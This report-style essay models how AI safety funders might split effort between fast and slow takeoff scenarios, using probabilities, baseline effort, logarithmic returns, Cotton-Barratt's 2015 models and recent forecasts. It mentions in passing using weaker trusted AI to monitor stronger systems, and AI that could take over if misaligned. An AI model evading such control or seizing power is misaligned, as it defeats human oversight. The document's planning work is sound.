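# Expected-value models for dividing AI safety effort across takeoff scenarios

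## What these models decide and the terms they use

AI safety is the work of preventing advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, above all a loss of human control over them. The people who do it have limited money and time, and much of what they could do would help only if AI develops in a certain way. Much depends on the length of the takeoff, the period between AI of roughly human ability and AI far beyond human ability in almost all areas. A fast takeoff lasts less than a year, and a slow takeoff lasts a year or more. Nobody knows which will happen, so people planning safety work have to decide how much effort to put into preparing for each. To compare the options, expected-value models multiply the probability of each scenario by the good that extra work would do there. The best division of effort is the one with the highest total.

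### The decision

A foundation with a fixed sum to grant, or a research group with a fixed number of staff, has to choose among projects. Some would help in any takeoff, but many would help only in some. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, argues that using weaker, trusted AI systems to train, monitor and restrain stronger ones works less well when capabilities rise quickly. MacAskill and Taylor also expect a slower takeoff to make it more likely that safety groups can hire AI workers of about human ability for an extended period, which might absorb far more money than hiring people can. Saving money for that period would work well if the takeoff lasted four years, but if it lasted eight weeks, most of the money would probably still be unspent at the end.

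People are making choices of this kind now. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (November 2026) argued that most nontechnical people in AI safety are following plans unlikely to pay off within 6 to 12 months, and that they should probably switch to ones that could, such as pressing AI companies or the state of California for a pause. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI of roughly human ability across a wide range of tasks.) His case rests mainly on a timeline, the time until AI reaches a stated level, rather than on takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from matching humans to far surpassing them. AI could match humans next year and take another five years to far surpass them, or it could match them in 2045 and far surpass them within five weeks.

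### Expected value, marginal value and the work of others

The expected value of an action is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. In its guide *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours gives the same score to a project with a 10% chance of solving a whole problem and to one that will certainly solve a tenth of it. It acknowledges that a cautious person might prefer the second project, but treats the equal score as a good approximation.

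To decide where the next researcher should work, one needs to know the marginal value of effort, which is the expected good from one more unit of effort, given what people are already doing. It is usually lower than the average good per unit, because people tend to take the best opportunities first. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* gives an example. The chance that the field averts disaster with 500 people seems much more than half the chance it would have with 1,000. The second 500 people therefore add less than the first 500 did, a pattern called "diminishing returns".

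Diminishing returns make it important to know how much work will happen anyway. The baseline effort in a scenario is the relevant work that others will have done on it by the time it matters, whatever the decision-maker does. Much of that work may lie in the future, but 80,000 Hours scores problems mainly on present spending and staff and says it has no general way of handling problems that will attract far more effort later. For takeoff scenarios, later effort could be most of the total. According to *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, in a slow takeoff many of the difficulties of controlling advanced AI will first appear in ordinary, less dangerous systems, where plenty of other people have reason to work on them. In a fast takeoff, the people already worried about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) would do most of the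 research.

Neglectedness is how small the baseline effort is. Tractability is how far a given proportional increase in work, a doubling for example, improves the outcome. In casual use "tractable" often means that one more person would help a lot, and this runs the two ideas together. 80,000 Hours keeps them apart by splitting the value of an extra person into three factors, which *Against neglectedness*, an essay critical of the framework, writes out in full:

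$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra person}}=\frac{\text{good done}}{\%\text{ of problem solved}}\times\frac{\%\text{ of problem solved}}{\%\text{ increase in resources}}\times\frac{\%\text{ increase in resources}}{\text{extra person}}$$

The first factor is the scale of the problem, the second its tractability (80,000 Hours prefers "solvability"), and the third its neglectedness. The intermediate units cancel when the factors are multiplied. One recruit is a 10% increase for a field of ten people and a 0.1% increase for a field of a thousand, and the whole advantage of a neglected field comes from that difference. According to the essay, the framework gives neglectedness too much weight. Whether it does in a particular case depends on how returns behave at low levels of effort. If ten people can achieve nothing until ninety more join them, adding only an eleventh still achieves nothing.

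### The general formula

Label the possible scenarios $s$. The decision-maker chooses an amount of effort $x_s$ for each, none of them negative, so as to

$$\text{maximise}\quad \sum_s p_s \times V_s \times f_s(b_s+x_s)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_s x_s = B.$$

The symbols stand for the following.

- $p_s$ is the probability that scenario $s$ happens.
- $V_s$ is the value of success there: how much better the world goes if safety work succeeds in that scenario than if it fails.
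- $b_s$ is the baseline effort, and $x_s$ the decision-maker's own effort.
- $f_s$ is the returns curve, the function that turns total effort in the scenario into a chance of success.
- $B$ is the budget, in the same units as the efforts.

The units of effort can be dollars or researcher-years, as long as the total includes everyone's work, weighted by relevance. A year on a side issue counts for less than a year on the main problem.

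The marginal value of effort in a scenario is the rate at which the total rises as $x_s$ rises:

$$p_s \times V_s \times f_s'(b_s+x_s),$$

where $f_s'$ is the slope of the returns curve at the current total. The part after the probability, $V_s \times f_s'$, is the leverage of the scenario, or the good that a unit of effort does if the scenario occurs. Forethought uses the word in much the same sense and likewise treats the probability of a scenario and the leverage within it as separate estimates. The separation is useful because two people can agree entirely about how likely a fast takeoff is and still disagree about how much anyone could do in one.

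In this simple form, the formula assumes that other people's effort does not react to what the decision-maker does, and that work aimed at one scenario achieves nothing in another. Neither assumption is quite true. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, adopts the first for the simpler of his two models, though he doubts it. On the second, Forethought points out that direct work aimed at an early arrival of advanced AI also builds a research community that can turn to other problems if advanced AI arrives late. Both assumptions can be relaxed with more algebra, but the effects of doing so are easier to see after working through a case that keeps them.

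### The two-scenario example

The rest of this report uses a small example with one fast takeoff scenario, one slow takeoff scenario and a budget of 100 units, which readers can think of as researcher-years.

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, $p$ | 30% | 70% |
| Baseline effort, $b$ | 20 | 200 |
| Value of success, $V$ | $V$ | $V$ (the same) |
| Returns curve, $f$ | $k\ln(20+x)$ | $k\ln(200+x)$, with the same $k$ |

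These round numbers are illustrative, and nobody measured them. Later steps change them one at a time to show which ones matter.

The curve $k\ln(\text{total effort})$ gives logarithmic returns, a common assumption for problems whose difficulty nobody knows. Each doubling of total effort adds the same amount to the chance of success, namely $k\ln 2$, or about $0.69k$. If $k$ were 0.1, a doubling would add about seven percentage points. So $k$ measures tractability, and the example makes the two takeoffs equally tractable. What differs is the cost of a doubling. In the fast takeoff, going from 20 to 40 takes 20 units of work; in the slow one, going from 200 to 400 takes 200 units and buys the same improvement. (A logarithm rises without limit and a probability cannot, so the curve can hold only over some middle range of effort. One could also add a constant to it, which would change the chance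 of success and leave the best split where it was.)

The slope of this curve is $k$ divided by total effort. Before the decision-maker has spent anything, the marginal value of effort is therefore

$$\text{fast: }\;\frac{0.3}{20}\,kV=0.0150\,kV\qquad\qquad\text{slow: }\;\frac{0.7}{200}\,kV=0.0035\,kV.$$

Although the slow takeoff is more than twice as likely, the first unit of effort does over four times as much expected good in the fast one. With these baselines, the first unit should go to the fast takeoff as long as its probability is above one in eleven. If the baselines were equal, the first unit should go to the slow takeoff because it is more likely.

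This applies only to the first unit. As total effort on the fast takeoff rises, the next unit there is worth less. If all 100 units went to it, the next would be worth $0.3\,kV/120$, or $0.0025\,kV$, which is less than the $0.0035\,kV$ that the first unit added to the slow scenario would be worth. The budget should therefore be split, and the full calculation, given later, assigns 76 units to the fast takeoff and 24 to the slow.

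### Why a probability estimate is not enough

Much of the argument about the future of AI concerns only $p_s$, the probability of each scenario. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, observes that people have paid far more attention to which timelines are likelier than to which ones they can have more impact in, although a planner needs both. In the example, planning only for the most probable scenario would put the whole budget into the slow takeoff, where the first unit is worth less than a quarter of what it would be worth in the fast one.

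Published estimates show how much the answer can change, though they concern arrival dates. *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) starts from AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough view of when the most important decisions about AI's effects will be made. He places 15% of their importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. These weights serve as $p_s$, although they differ slightly from probabilities of AI arriving in each period. tlevin multiplies the earliest weight by 3 and the latest by one third, arguing that early scenarios are more neglected and that people can target their work at them more precisely. This gives 45, 25, 20 and about 13. Rescaled to total 100%, the period before 2029 goes from the smallest weight to the largest, at roughly 44%, while the period after 2036 falls to 13%.

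The multipliers behind this reversal are uncertain because they come from the median answers to a somewhat different question in a 2024 survey inside one organisation, and tlevin says they may be totally wrong. Such a list ranks periods by the value of a little extra effort now, which is enough for one person choosing whether to take a two-year degree (tlevin's own case). A large funder's spending would change the ranking, as in the example above, so the funder would also need the returns curve.

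Cotton-Barratt had made the same general point eleven years earlier. He compared AI arriving within two decades with AI arriving in the five or so decades after that, at a time when, by his account, almost everyone thought the later arrival much more likely. His formula was

$$v(X)=p(X)\times m(X),$$

where $p(X)$ is the probability of having to face problem $X$ and $m(X)$ is the probability that a marginal unit of work solves it. This is the marginal form of the general formula with $V$ set to the same value in both scenarios. The greater probability of the later arrival counts in favour of work on it, he wrote, but other factors could outweigh it, among them the many times greater amount of work that the later problem may receive before anyone needs the solution.

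### The models that exist

Few explicit models of this decision exist, and most of them, including Cotton-Barratt's and tlevin's, sort scenarios by when advanced AI arrives. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* also starts from uncertain arrival dates, but it deals more with when to spend a budget than with which scenario to spend it on. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) does model takeoff, but it divides a single AI company's computing power among making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. It follows the company through one takeoff, which lasts 18 months at full speed.

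The best-known argument about how to divide safety effort across takeoff scenarios has no equations. Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed in 2014 that safety research should generally concentrate on fast takeoffs, because others will do much less work in them. A project abstract on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, comes closer to a full model. It describes a plan to estimate the marginal cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, with diminishing returns, across scenarios that differ in when the first human-level AI arrives and whether better systems rapidly supersede it.

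The general formula works whatever the label $s$ stands for, so the arithmetic of the arrival-date models applies to takeoff speeds too. But anyone who uses the models this way has to estimate the probabilities, baselines and returns again. Forethought thinks takeoff will probably be slower if AI arrives later, so an estimate about early arrival contains some information about fast takeoff, but it can't replace a separate estimate. For example, the baseline effort for "AI before 2029" includes work only up to 2029, whereas a fast takeoff that begins in 2045 would have sixteen more years of other people's safety work behind it.

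## Defining the takeoff scenarios and giving them probabilities

Each possible future should fall into exactly one scenario, because overlaps or gaps in the list can by themselves distort the formula's answer. A planner who lists "fast takeoff" and "AI before 2030" as separate scenarios counts a fast takeoff in 2028 twice. One who lists only takeoffs of under a year and over five years omits a three-year takeoff. The list should also cover futures in which AI reaches human level and then stalls. If a slow takeoff is any that lasts a year or more, these futures count as slow, so the 70% in the two-scenario example includes them.

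The scenarios should also call for different work. If a planner would fund the same projects for a six-month takeoff as for a nine-month one, separating the two only adds another probability to guess. Scenarios are worth separating where the best plan changes. For example, Forethought's idea of saving money to hire AI workers suits a takeoff of several years but not one of several weeks. One year is a round number between those lengths, and a planner with other projects might prefer a different boundary.

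### Three measures of takeoff speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* measured takeoff by capability, as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, but both endpoints are vague. AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra's essay *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published on Planned Obsolescence, points out that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to mean a milder version. This makes their takeoff look longer because it starts earlier, even if they agree with everyone else about when superintelligence will arrive.

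Cotra prefers to measure how fast physical technology will advance once AI can do all the scientists' intellectual work. The measure is how many years of progress fields such as batteries, materials and robotics will make in each calendar year, where a year of progress is their average annual progress over the last 20 years. A third measure is economic output. Under a definition the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018, takeoff is slow if the world economy completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year.

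The same forecast can be fast on the first measure and slow on the other two. Suppose AI matches human researchers in January 2028 and far surpasses them by August. Laboratories and factories take time to build, so physical technology reaches ten times its old pace only in 2031. World output doubles between 2028 and 2032, and doubles again during 2033. Measured by capability, this takeoff lasts seven months. It is slow on the other two measures because physical technology takes three years to speed up and output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one.

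The right measure of takeoff speed depends on the danger. For people designing ways to control AI systems, the relevant measure is capability, because they need to know how soon the systems will become more capable than their overseers. For military risks, physical technology may matter more. The Planned Obsolescence essay notes that a country six months ahead in AI could probably impose its will on all the others if that lead brought weapons centuries ahead of theirs. The lead would matter much less if it brought only slightly better weapons. The two-scenario example defines fast and slow takeoff by capability, so a probability estimated from economic growth would need to be converted before being used there.

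### How takeoff speed relates to arrival date

Takeoff speed and arrival date can combine in four ways, and each leaves safety researchers in a different position.

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI by 2030 | Little safety work done beforehand, and little time to add to it | Little safety work done beforehand, but a year or more to study the new systems and hire AI workers |
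| Human-level AI after 2030 | Perhaps decades of safety work beforehand, possibly on other kinds of AI, with little time to adapt it | Perhaps decades of safety work beforehand, and time to adapt it |

Forecasters disagree about which combinations are likely. In their research note for Forethought, MacAskill and Taylor give two reasons to expect slower takeoffs after later arrivals. First, AI can speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips and expanding chip production. Better software takes effect fastest, and companies will probably automate that work first, so an early takeoff would depend mainly on software and a later one more on chip production. Second, if each improvement in AI is hard to achieve, AI will take longer both to reach human level and to go beyond it.

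Simulations give a similar result. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, tracks how long AI takes to double the boost it gives to AI research. In 17% of all simulations, improvements in AI's research judgement alone are enough to make each doubling take less than about 70% as long as the one before. The share is 35% among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. Some of that difference comes from a correlation the modellers built in between how quickly AI improves at coding and how quickly it improves at research judgement.

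Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those modellers, isn't sure the link is right. He argued in an online discussion in 2020 that a later arrival makes a fast takeoff more likely, because more spare hardware will have accumulated for the first capable system to use and because a new kind of AI is more likely to have triggered the takeoff. In December 2025 he still found the hardware argument somewhat persuasive, and added that the first methods to reach the threshold may use computing power inefficiently, which leaves room for quick gains. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It argues that only a handful of companies lead the field now, so they could more easily agree to go slowly than a larger number could later.

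Takeoff speed seems to depend a lot on why AI arrives late. If it is late because every step is difficult, the steps after human level will probably be difficult too. If the delay is because researchers lack one idea while computing power accumulates, progress could be very quick once somebody has it.

This disagreement matters to anyone who uses arrival date as a proxy for takeoff speed. Suppose human-level AI is equally likely to arrive by 2030 or after it, and 30% of takeoffs are fast. On MacAskill and Taylor's view, the chance of a fast takeoff might be 45% after an early arrival and 15% after a late one, in which case three quarters of fast takeoffs would follow an early arrival. On Kokotajlo's view, the figures might be reversed, and only a quarter would. A funder who backed early-arrival projects to prepare for fast takeoffs would therefore miss a quarter of them in the first case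 and three quarters in the second. The baseline effort would also differ.

The stand-in also replaces a 30% probability with 50%. In the two-scenario example, this change is enough to put the whole budget into the fast takeoff. With all 100 units there, the next unit would still be worth $0.5\,kV/120$, or about $0.0042\,kV$, while the first unit in the slow takeoff would be worth $0.5\,kV/200$, or $0.0025\,kV$.

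### Probabilities for takeoff speed

Forecasters publish probabilities for takeoff speed much less often than for arrival dates. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, a modeller at the AI Futures Project, gave a 30% chance that AI would go from automating all of a leading company's coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 60% chance that it would do so within three years. He defined superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. With his inputs, the project's model had produced 26% and 43%. He raised both figures partly because the model leaves out automated chip production and wider economic automation, which could speed up takeoff if software improvements alone were not enough.

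Lifland's 30% happens to equal the illustrative figure in the two-scenario example, but he measures takeoff from the automation of coding, which will probably come before AI matches humans in most other areas. Any takeoff that takes under a year by his measure would also take under a year from human-level AI, and so would some that take longer by his measure. His forecast therefore implies at least a 30% chance of a fast takeoff.

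An older estimate, from *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, gives about a 25% chance that takeoff lasts under one year, 50% under three and 80% under ten, if AGI arrives by 2100. It defines takeoff as the period from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. That period ends at about the point where the takeoff from human-level to far superhuman AI begins, so averaging the two sets of numbers would make no sense.

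### Probabilities for the automation of AI research

Forecasts of arrival dates are more common, and many now concern when AI will be able to do all AI research and development. In March 2026 Greenblatt put the chance of this at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He mostly did not adjust these numbers for other experts' opinions, and said that doing so would make his distribution a little wider and its median later.

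Greenblatt was responding to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord argues for spreading probability over a wide range of dates. Ord says well-informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow range must assume the others see less clearly. Many of those people also have broad ranges. Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, thought at the time that 2028 was the most likely single year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave a 27% chance of it happening by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord's forecast is for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

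New evidence arrived in November from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which spent eleven weeks studying how far AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

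METR's tests of public models show fast but uneven progress. In its original results, the length of the tasks that leading models could complete, measured by how long they take people, doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models do worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful. Companies have improved AI at coding and mathematics by training it on problems whose answers a computer can check, which is harder to do for work such as choosing a new research direction.

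Because of METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without it, will probably arrive in 2027. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by a substantial amount, so anyone who thinks a pause is possible would need to lower the probability before using it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of the same milestone in 2027 at a little under 50%.

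| Forecast | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, March 2026 | AI does all AI research and development | 25% within 2.5 years, 50% within 5 |
| Ord for Forethought, March 2026 | AI that could take over if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress | Median 2038 |
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
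| Mowshowitz, 18 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

Ord also gave about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, which now looks low. His argument for a wide range holds up better, because it rests on disagreement among informed people, who still disagree.

The November evidence should probably change the probability of a fast takeoff less than it changes arrival dates. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats it as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. For progress to keep accelerating without extra computing power, better AI has to supply more research labour, the labour has to produce more research, and the research has to make AI better still. Davidson now thinks the first step is much stronger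 than he had believed. On the second, Anthropic's doubled pace rules out the view that a shortage of computing power makes extra labour nearly useless, but the shortage could still limit progress later. His view of the third changed only a little, and he concludes that it "still could go either way". Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, he expects full automation to make it two to three times faster.

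In the AI Futures Project model, the fastest takeoffs usually come from AI getting better at choosing research directions and learning from experiments, because better coding helps less and less once computing power runs short. So if AI can finish ever longer coding tasks but can't yet design a useful experiment, that is stronger evidence that advanced AI will arrive early than that takeoff will be fast.

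### How past forecasts have erred

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with strong records on geopolitical questions) and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to eighteen would have done well. Todd's own March 2025 forecasts for the end of 2026 also underestimated progress.

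The most aggressive forecast isn't necessarily the best one. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted. By July, a preliminary update had raised this to 75%. They then erred in the other direction. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November, yet they read the METR study as showing that it was.

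These results are a reason to widen a forecast and perhaps bring its arrival dates forward. They provide much less evidence about takeoff speed, because the scores cover AI's progress over one short period, and nobody can score forecasts of a takeoff's length until one has happened.

### Mistakes in using the probabilities

A plan based only on the median ignores most of the forecast. On Lifland's figures, the median time from automated coding to superintelligence is between one and three years. A planner who prepared only for a two-year takeoff would neglect a 30% chance of less than one year and a 40% chance of more than three. Ord makes the same point about arrival dates by dividing Kokotajlo's distribution into US presidential terms. The next term is the most likely, at 35%, but the current term gets 28% and all terms after the next get 37% combined. Mowshowitz would reject any plan that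 needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback if the crucial events come later.

*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists mixing milestones as an error, and it is an easy one to make because forecasters use the same words for different things. The error is especially harmful when someone estimates a takeoff's length by subtracting one median date from another. For example, there might be three equally likely futures. In the first, AI matches humans at the start of 2028 and far surpasses them six months later. In the second, it matches them at the start of 2030 and takes eight years to far surpass them. In the third, it matches them at the start of 2035 and again takes six months. The median start is the beginning of 2030 and the median finish is the middle of 2035, which suggests a takeoff of five and a half years, even though two of the three takeoffs last only six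 months.

A subtler mistake is to count futures in which no work could matter when dividing effort. Some takeoffs might be so quick that no earlier work would help. In the 2020 discussion, Kokotajlo compared such cases to a black hole headed for Earth, which planners can ignore because they could do nothing about it. Such futures should be a separate scenario with no leverage, so that the model assigns them no effort however probable they are. A low chance of success isn't enough to put a future in this group, since work might still raise the chance.

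Counting hopeless cases as part of another scenario changes the split. Suppose 10 of the 30 percentage points assigned to a fast takeoff belong to hopeless cases. Effort should then be allocated using a 20% probability for a fast takeoff, and the best division of the 100 units changes from 76 for the fast takeoff and 24 for the slow one to about 51 and 49.

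## Estimating how much work others will do in each scenario

In the two-scenario example, the slow takeoff is 2.3 times as likely as the fast one but has ten times the baseline effort, so the first units of effort go to the fast takeoff. Forecasters publish many probabilities, but hardly anyone publishes estimates of baseline effort, so planners have to make their own.

### The argument from neglectedness

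Cotton-Barratt and Ord made the case for a large gap between the baselines in 2014. In a slow takeoff, they argued, concern about AI would spread far beyond the researchers who already worked on it, because everyone could see the danger approaching. Public support might match or exceed that for work on climate change, and could produce "perhaps hundreds of times" as much safety work as people had done before. Each researcher's work might also be several times more valuable, because they could study the actual systems. Researchers who don't yet know what form advanced AI will take spend some of their time on problems that never arise, a handicap Cotton-Barratt and Ord call nearsightedness.

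A fast takeoff leaves little time for any of this. Most of the relevant work would predate the takeoff, and one more researcher would add a larger share to it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised aiming direct safety research at fast takeoffs as a hedge, because they thought a slow takeoff was much more likely to end well. They did not extend this advice to decisions that might change the speed of takeoff.

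They offered no data for "hundreds of times", but the conclusion would hold here even if that were a tenfold exaggeration. With the example's probabilities, a planner would spend the whole budget of 100 on the fast takeoff once the slow takeoff's baseline reached 280, or 14 times the fast one's. At a baseline of 2,000, or 100 times the fast one's, the first unit of effort would do over 40 times as much expected good in the fast takeoff as in the slow one.

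The argument for preparing for fast takeoffs gets weaker as people act on it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that safety researchers had already accepted it and were mostly preparing for fast takeoffs. Anyone who joins them adds to the baseline of work on that scenario. In the example, if other people raised that baseline from 20 to 86, the first unit of additional work would be worth the same in either scenario, and above 86 it should go to the slow takeoff.

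### Cotton-Barratt's first model

The earliest explicit model of neglectedness in AI safety seems to be Cotton-Barratt's 2015 comparison of arrival dates. He labelled arrival within 20 years S ("soon") and arrival in 20 to 70 years L ("later"). His formula $v=p\times m$ requires an estimate of $m$, the chance that a little extra work solves the problem.

He assumed logarithmic returns, which make $m$ proportional to one divided by total resources, and allowed for nearsightedness by multiplying by the relevance of work done now:

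$$m(X)=\frac{n(X)}{r(X)}.$$

Here $n(X)$ is the relevance of an extra unit of present work on problem $X$, and $r(X)$ is everything that people will have put into the problem by the time they need the solution, again weighted by relevance. Dividing the value of work on S by the value of work on L gives

$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)}=\frac{p(S)}{p(L)}\times\frac{n(S)}{n(L)}\times\frac{r(L)}{r(S)}.$$

The resources ratio is inverted relative to the other two because the case for working on the early problem gets stronger as the later problem receives more work. In the two-scenario example, which assumes equal relevance, the same formula gives $(0.3/0.7)\times 1\times(200/20) \approx 4.3$, so the first unit of work is about 4.3 times as valuable when directed at the fast takeoff. A longer version in the appendix adds a term for uncertainty about each problem's difficulty. Cotton-Barratt left this term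 out of the main text because he thought it would seldom change the answer by more than a factor of two.

For numbers he asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 8, after a discussion | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of present work, soon to later | 5, without discussion | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
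| Total resources, later to soon | 5, without discussion | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Work done so far, later to soon | 5, without discussion | 3 | 1–10 |

Multiplying the medians of the top three rows gives $0.22\times1.5\times10=3.3$, so extra work on the early problem was worth about three times as much as extra work on the later one, even though the typical respondent thought early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

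### A second model, in which work attracts more work

The bottom row of the table comes from a model in which Cotton-Barratt dropped the assumption that work done today doesn't affect how much other people do later. A new research group trains students and publishes papers that bring in more researchers. So he assumed the opposite extreme, that the total work on each problem grows exponentially and all of the growth comes from earlier work.

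Suppose people have done 100 researcher-years of work on a problem, and the total will reach 5,000 by the time anyone needs the solution. In the first model, an extra year now is still just one year at the end, or 0.02% of the total. In the second model, it raises the total by 1% now and keeps it 1% higher throughout, so it has become 50 extra years by the end. With logarithmic returns, a 1% larger total adds the same amount to the chance of success whatever the total is. The final total therefore drops out, and all that matters is how large a share one year is of the work done so far. Writing $h(X)$ for that past work,

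$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)}=\frac{p(S)}{p(L)}\times\frac{h(L)}{h(S)}.$$

The medians now give $0.22\times3=0.66$, which reverses the answer. Work on the later problem comes out about one and a half times as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The second favours the later problem partly because it lets attention grow for up to 70 years without levelling off, which he thought unrealistic. He concluded that work on the later problem is mainly useful for attracting more work, and that people doing it should choose projects accordingly.

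### How far the 2015 estimates can be trusted

The estimates behind the medians vary widely. In the first model, multiplying the lowest estimates gives about 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. In the second, the range is 0.17 to 17. Probably no one person held all the lowest or all the highest views, so these are outer limits, but Cotton-Barratt noted that swapping one person's estimates for another's could turn a clear preference for early work into a clear preference for later work. Estimates varied most for total resources, where the highest was 21 times the lowest. For probability, the highest was ten times the lowest. He took the results as weak support for more work on early arrival, and as stronger support for the view that neither problem beats the other by several orders of magnitude.

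The probability ratio has since moved closer to 1 than to 0.22. His early period ended in 2035, and even Toby Ord, whose 2026 forecast is later than most, has a median of 2038 for a somewhat different milestone. With the other medians unchanged, the first model would favour early arrival by 15 to 1 and the second by 3 to 1, so both would now rank the same problem first. But the other medians are eleven years old, and anyone using the models today should replace them too.

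Cotton-Barratt also considered whether people left to themselves would work too little on scenarios where AI arrives early. People tend to prefer close, concrete problems, which would draw them to these scenarios, but they also hate looking silly. Someone who spends years preparing for an event with a 1% chance has a 99% chance of seeming to have wasted that time. He thought the fear of looking silly was probably stronger than the preference for close problems. That fear would be weaker for a fast takeoff with a 30% chance, but it would still be present.

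### When the baseline is uncertain

The value of extra work depends on one divided by the total amount of work, $r$. Cotton-Barratt points out that when a planner is unsure how much work others will do, the right input is therefore the average of $1/r$. This is larger than one divided by the average of $r$, so putting the average amount of work into the formula gives the wrong answer.

The difference can be big enough to change the decision. In the example, the slow takeoff has a baseline of 200. Suppose instead that the world might respond strongly to a slow takeoff or hardly at all, so that the baseline is equally likely to be 380 or 20. The average is still 200. But

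$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{20}+\frac{1}{380}\right)\approx0.0263=\frac{1}{38},$$

so the first unit is worth as much as it would be with a certain baseline of 38. Multiplied by the 70% probability, that is $0.0184\,kV$, which is more than the $0.0150\,kV$ available in the fast takeoff. The first unit should now go to the slow takeoff, although nobody has changed their mind about the probabilities or the average amount of work.

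This advantage shrinks quickly as effort increases. After 20 units in the slow takeoff, the two possible totals are 40 and 400, and the next unit there is worth only $0.0096\,kV$. Someone with many units to allocate therefore has to average the slope again at each level of effort, and can't simply replace 200 with 38. The same correction applies to the fast takeoff if its baseline is uncertain.

In practice, the calculation depends mostly on the cases in which others do very little. For Cotton-Barratt and Ord's argument, the probability that the expected rush of safety work fails to happen matters more than whether it would increase that work a hundredfold or a thousandfold.

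### How many people work on AI safety now

An estimate can start from the current size of the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 600 full-time staff in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The figures for each organisation come from team pages, LinkedIn and published research, and the author describes the final step as an intuitive guess. The count excludes people who spend only part of their time on safety. Readers were surprised that it included so few staff at Google DeepMind (30) and Anthropic (40). One noticed that the figures for past years had risen since the previous edition and suggested that the current total might be too low by 50–100%, although the author attributed some of the rise to a change of method. The true figure for 2025 was probably between 1,100 and 2,200.

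Technical staff grow by 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30% in the author's fitted trends. These rates would increase the number of people from 1,100 to about 1,400 in 2026. The 2022 edition's count of 400 people would imply growth of 40% a year, but the later count covers more organisations.

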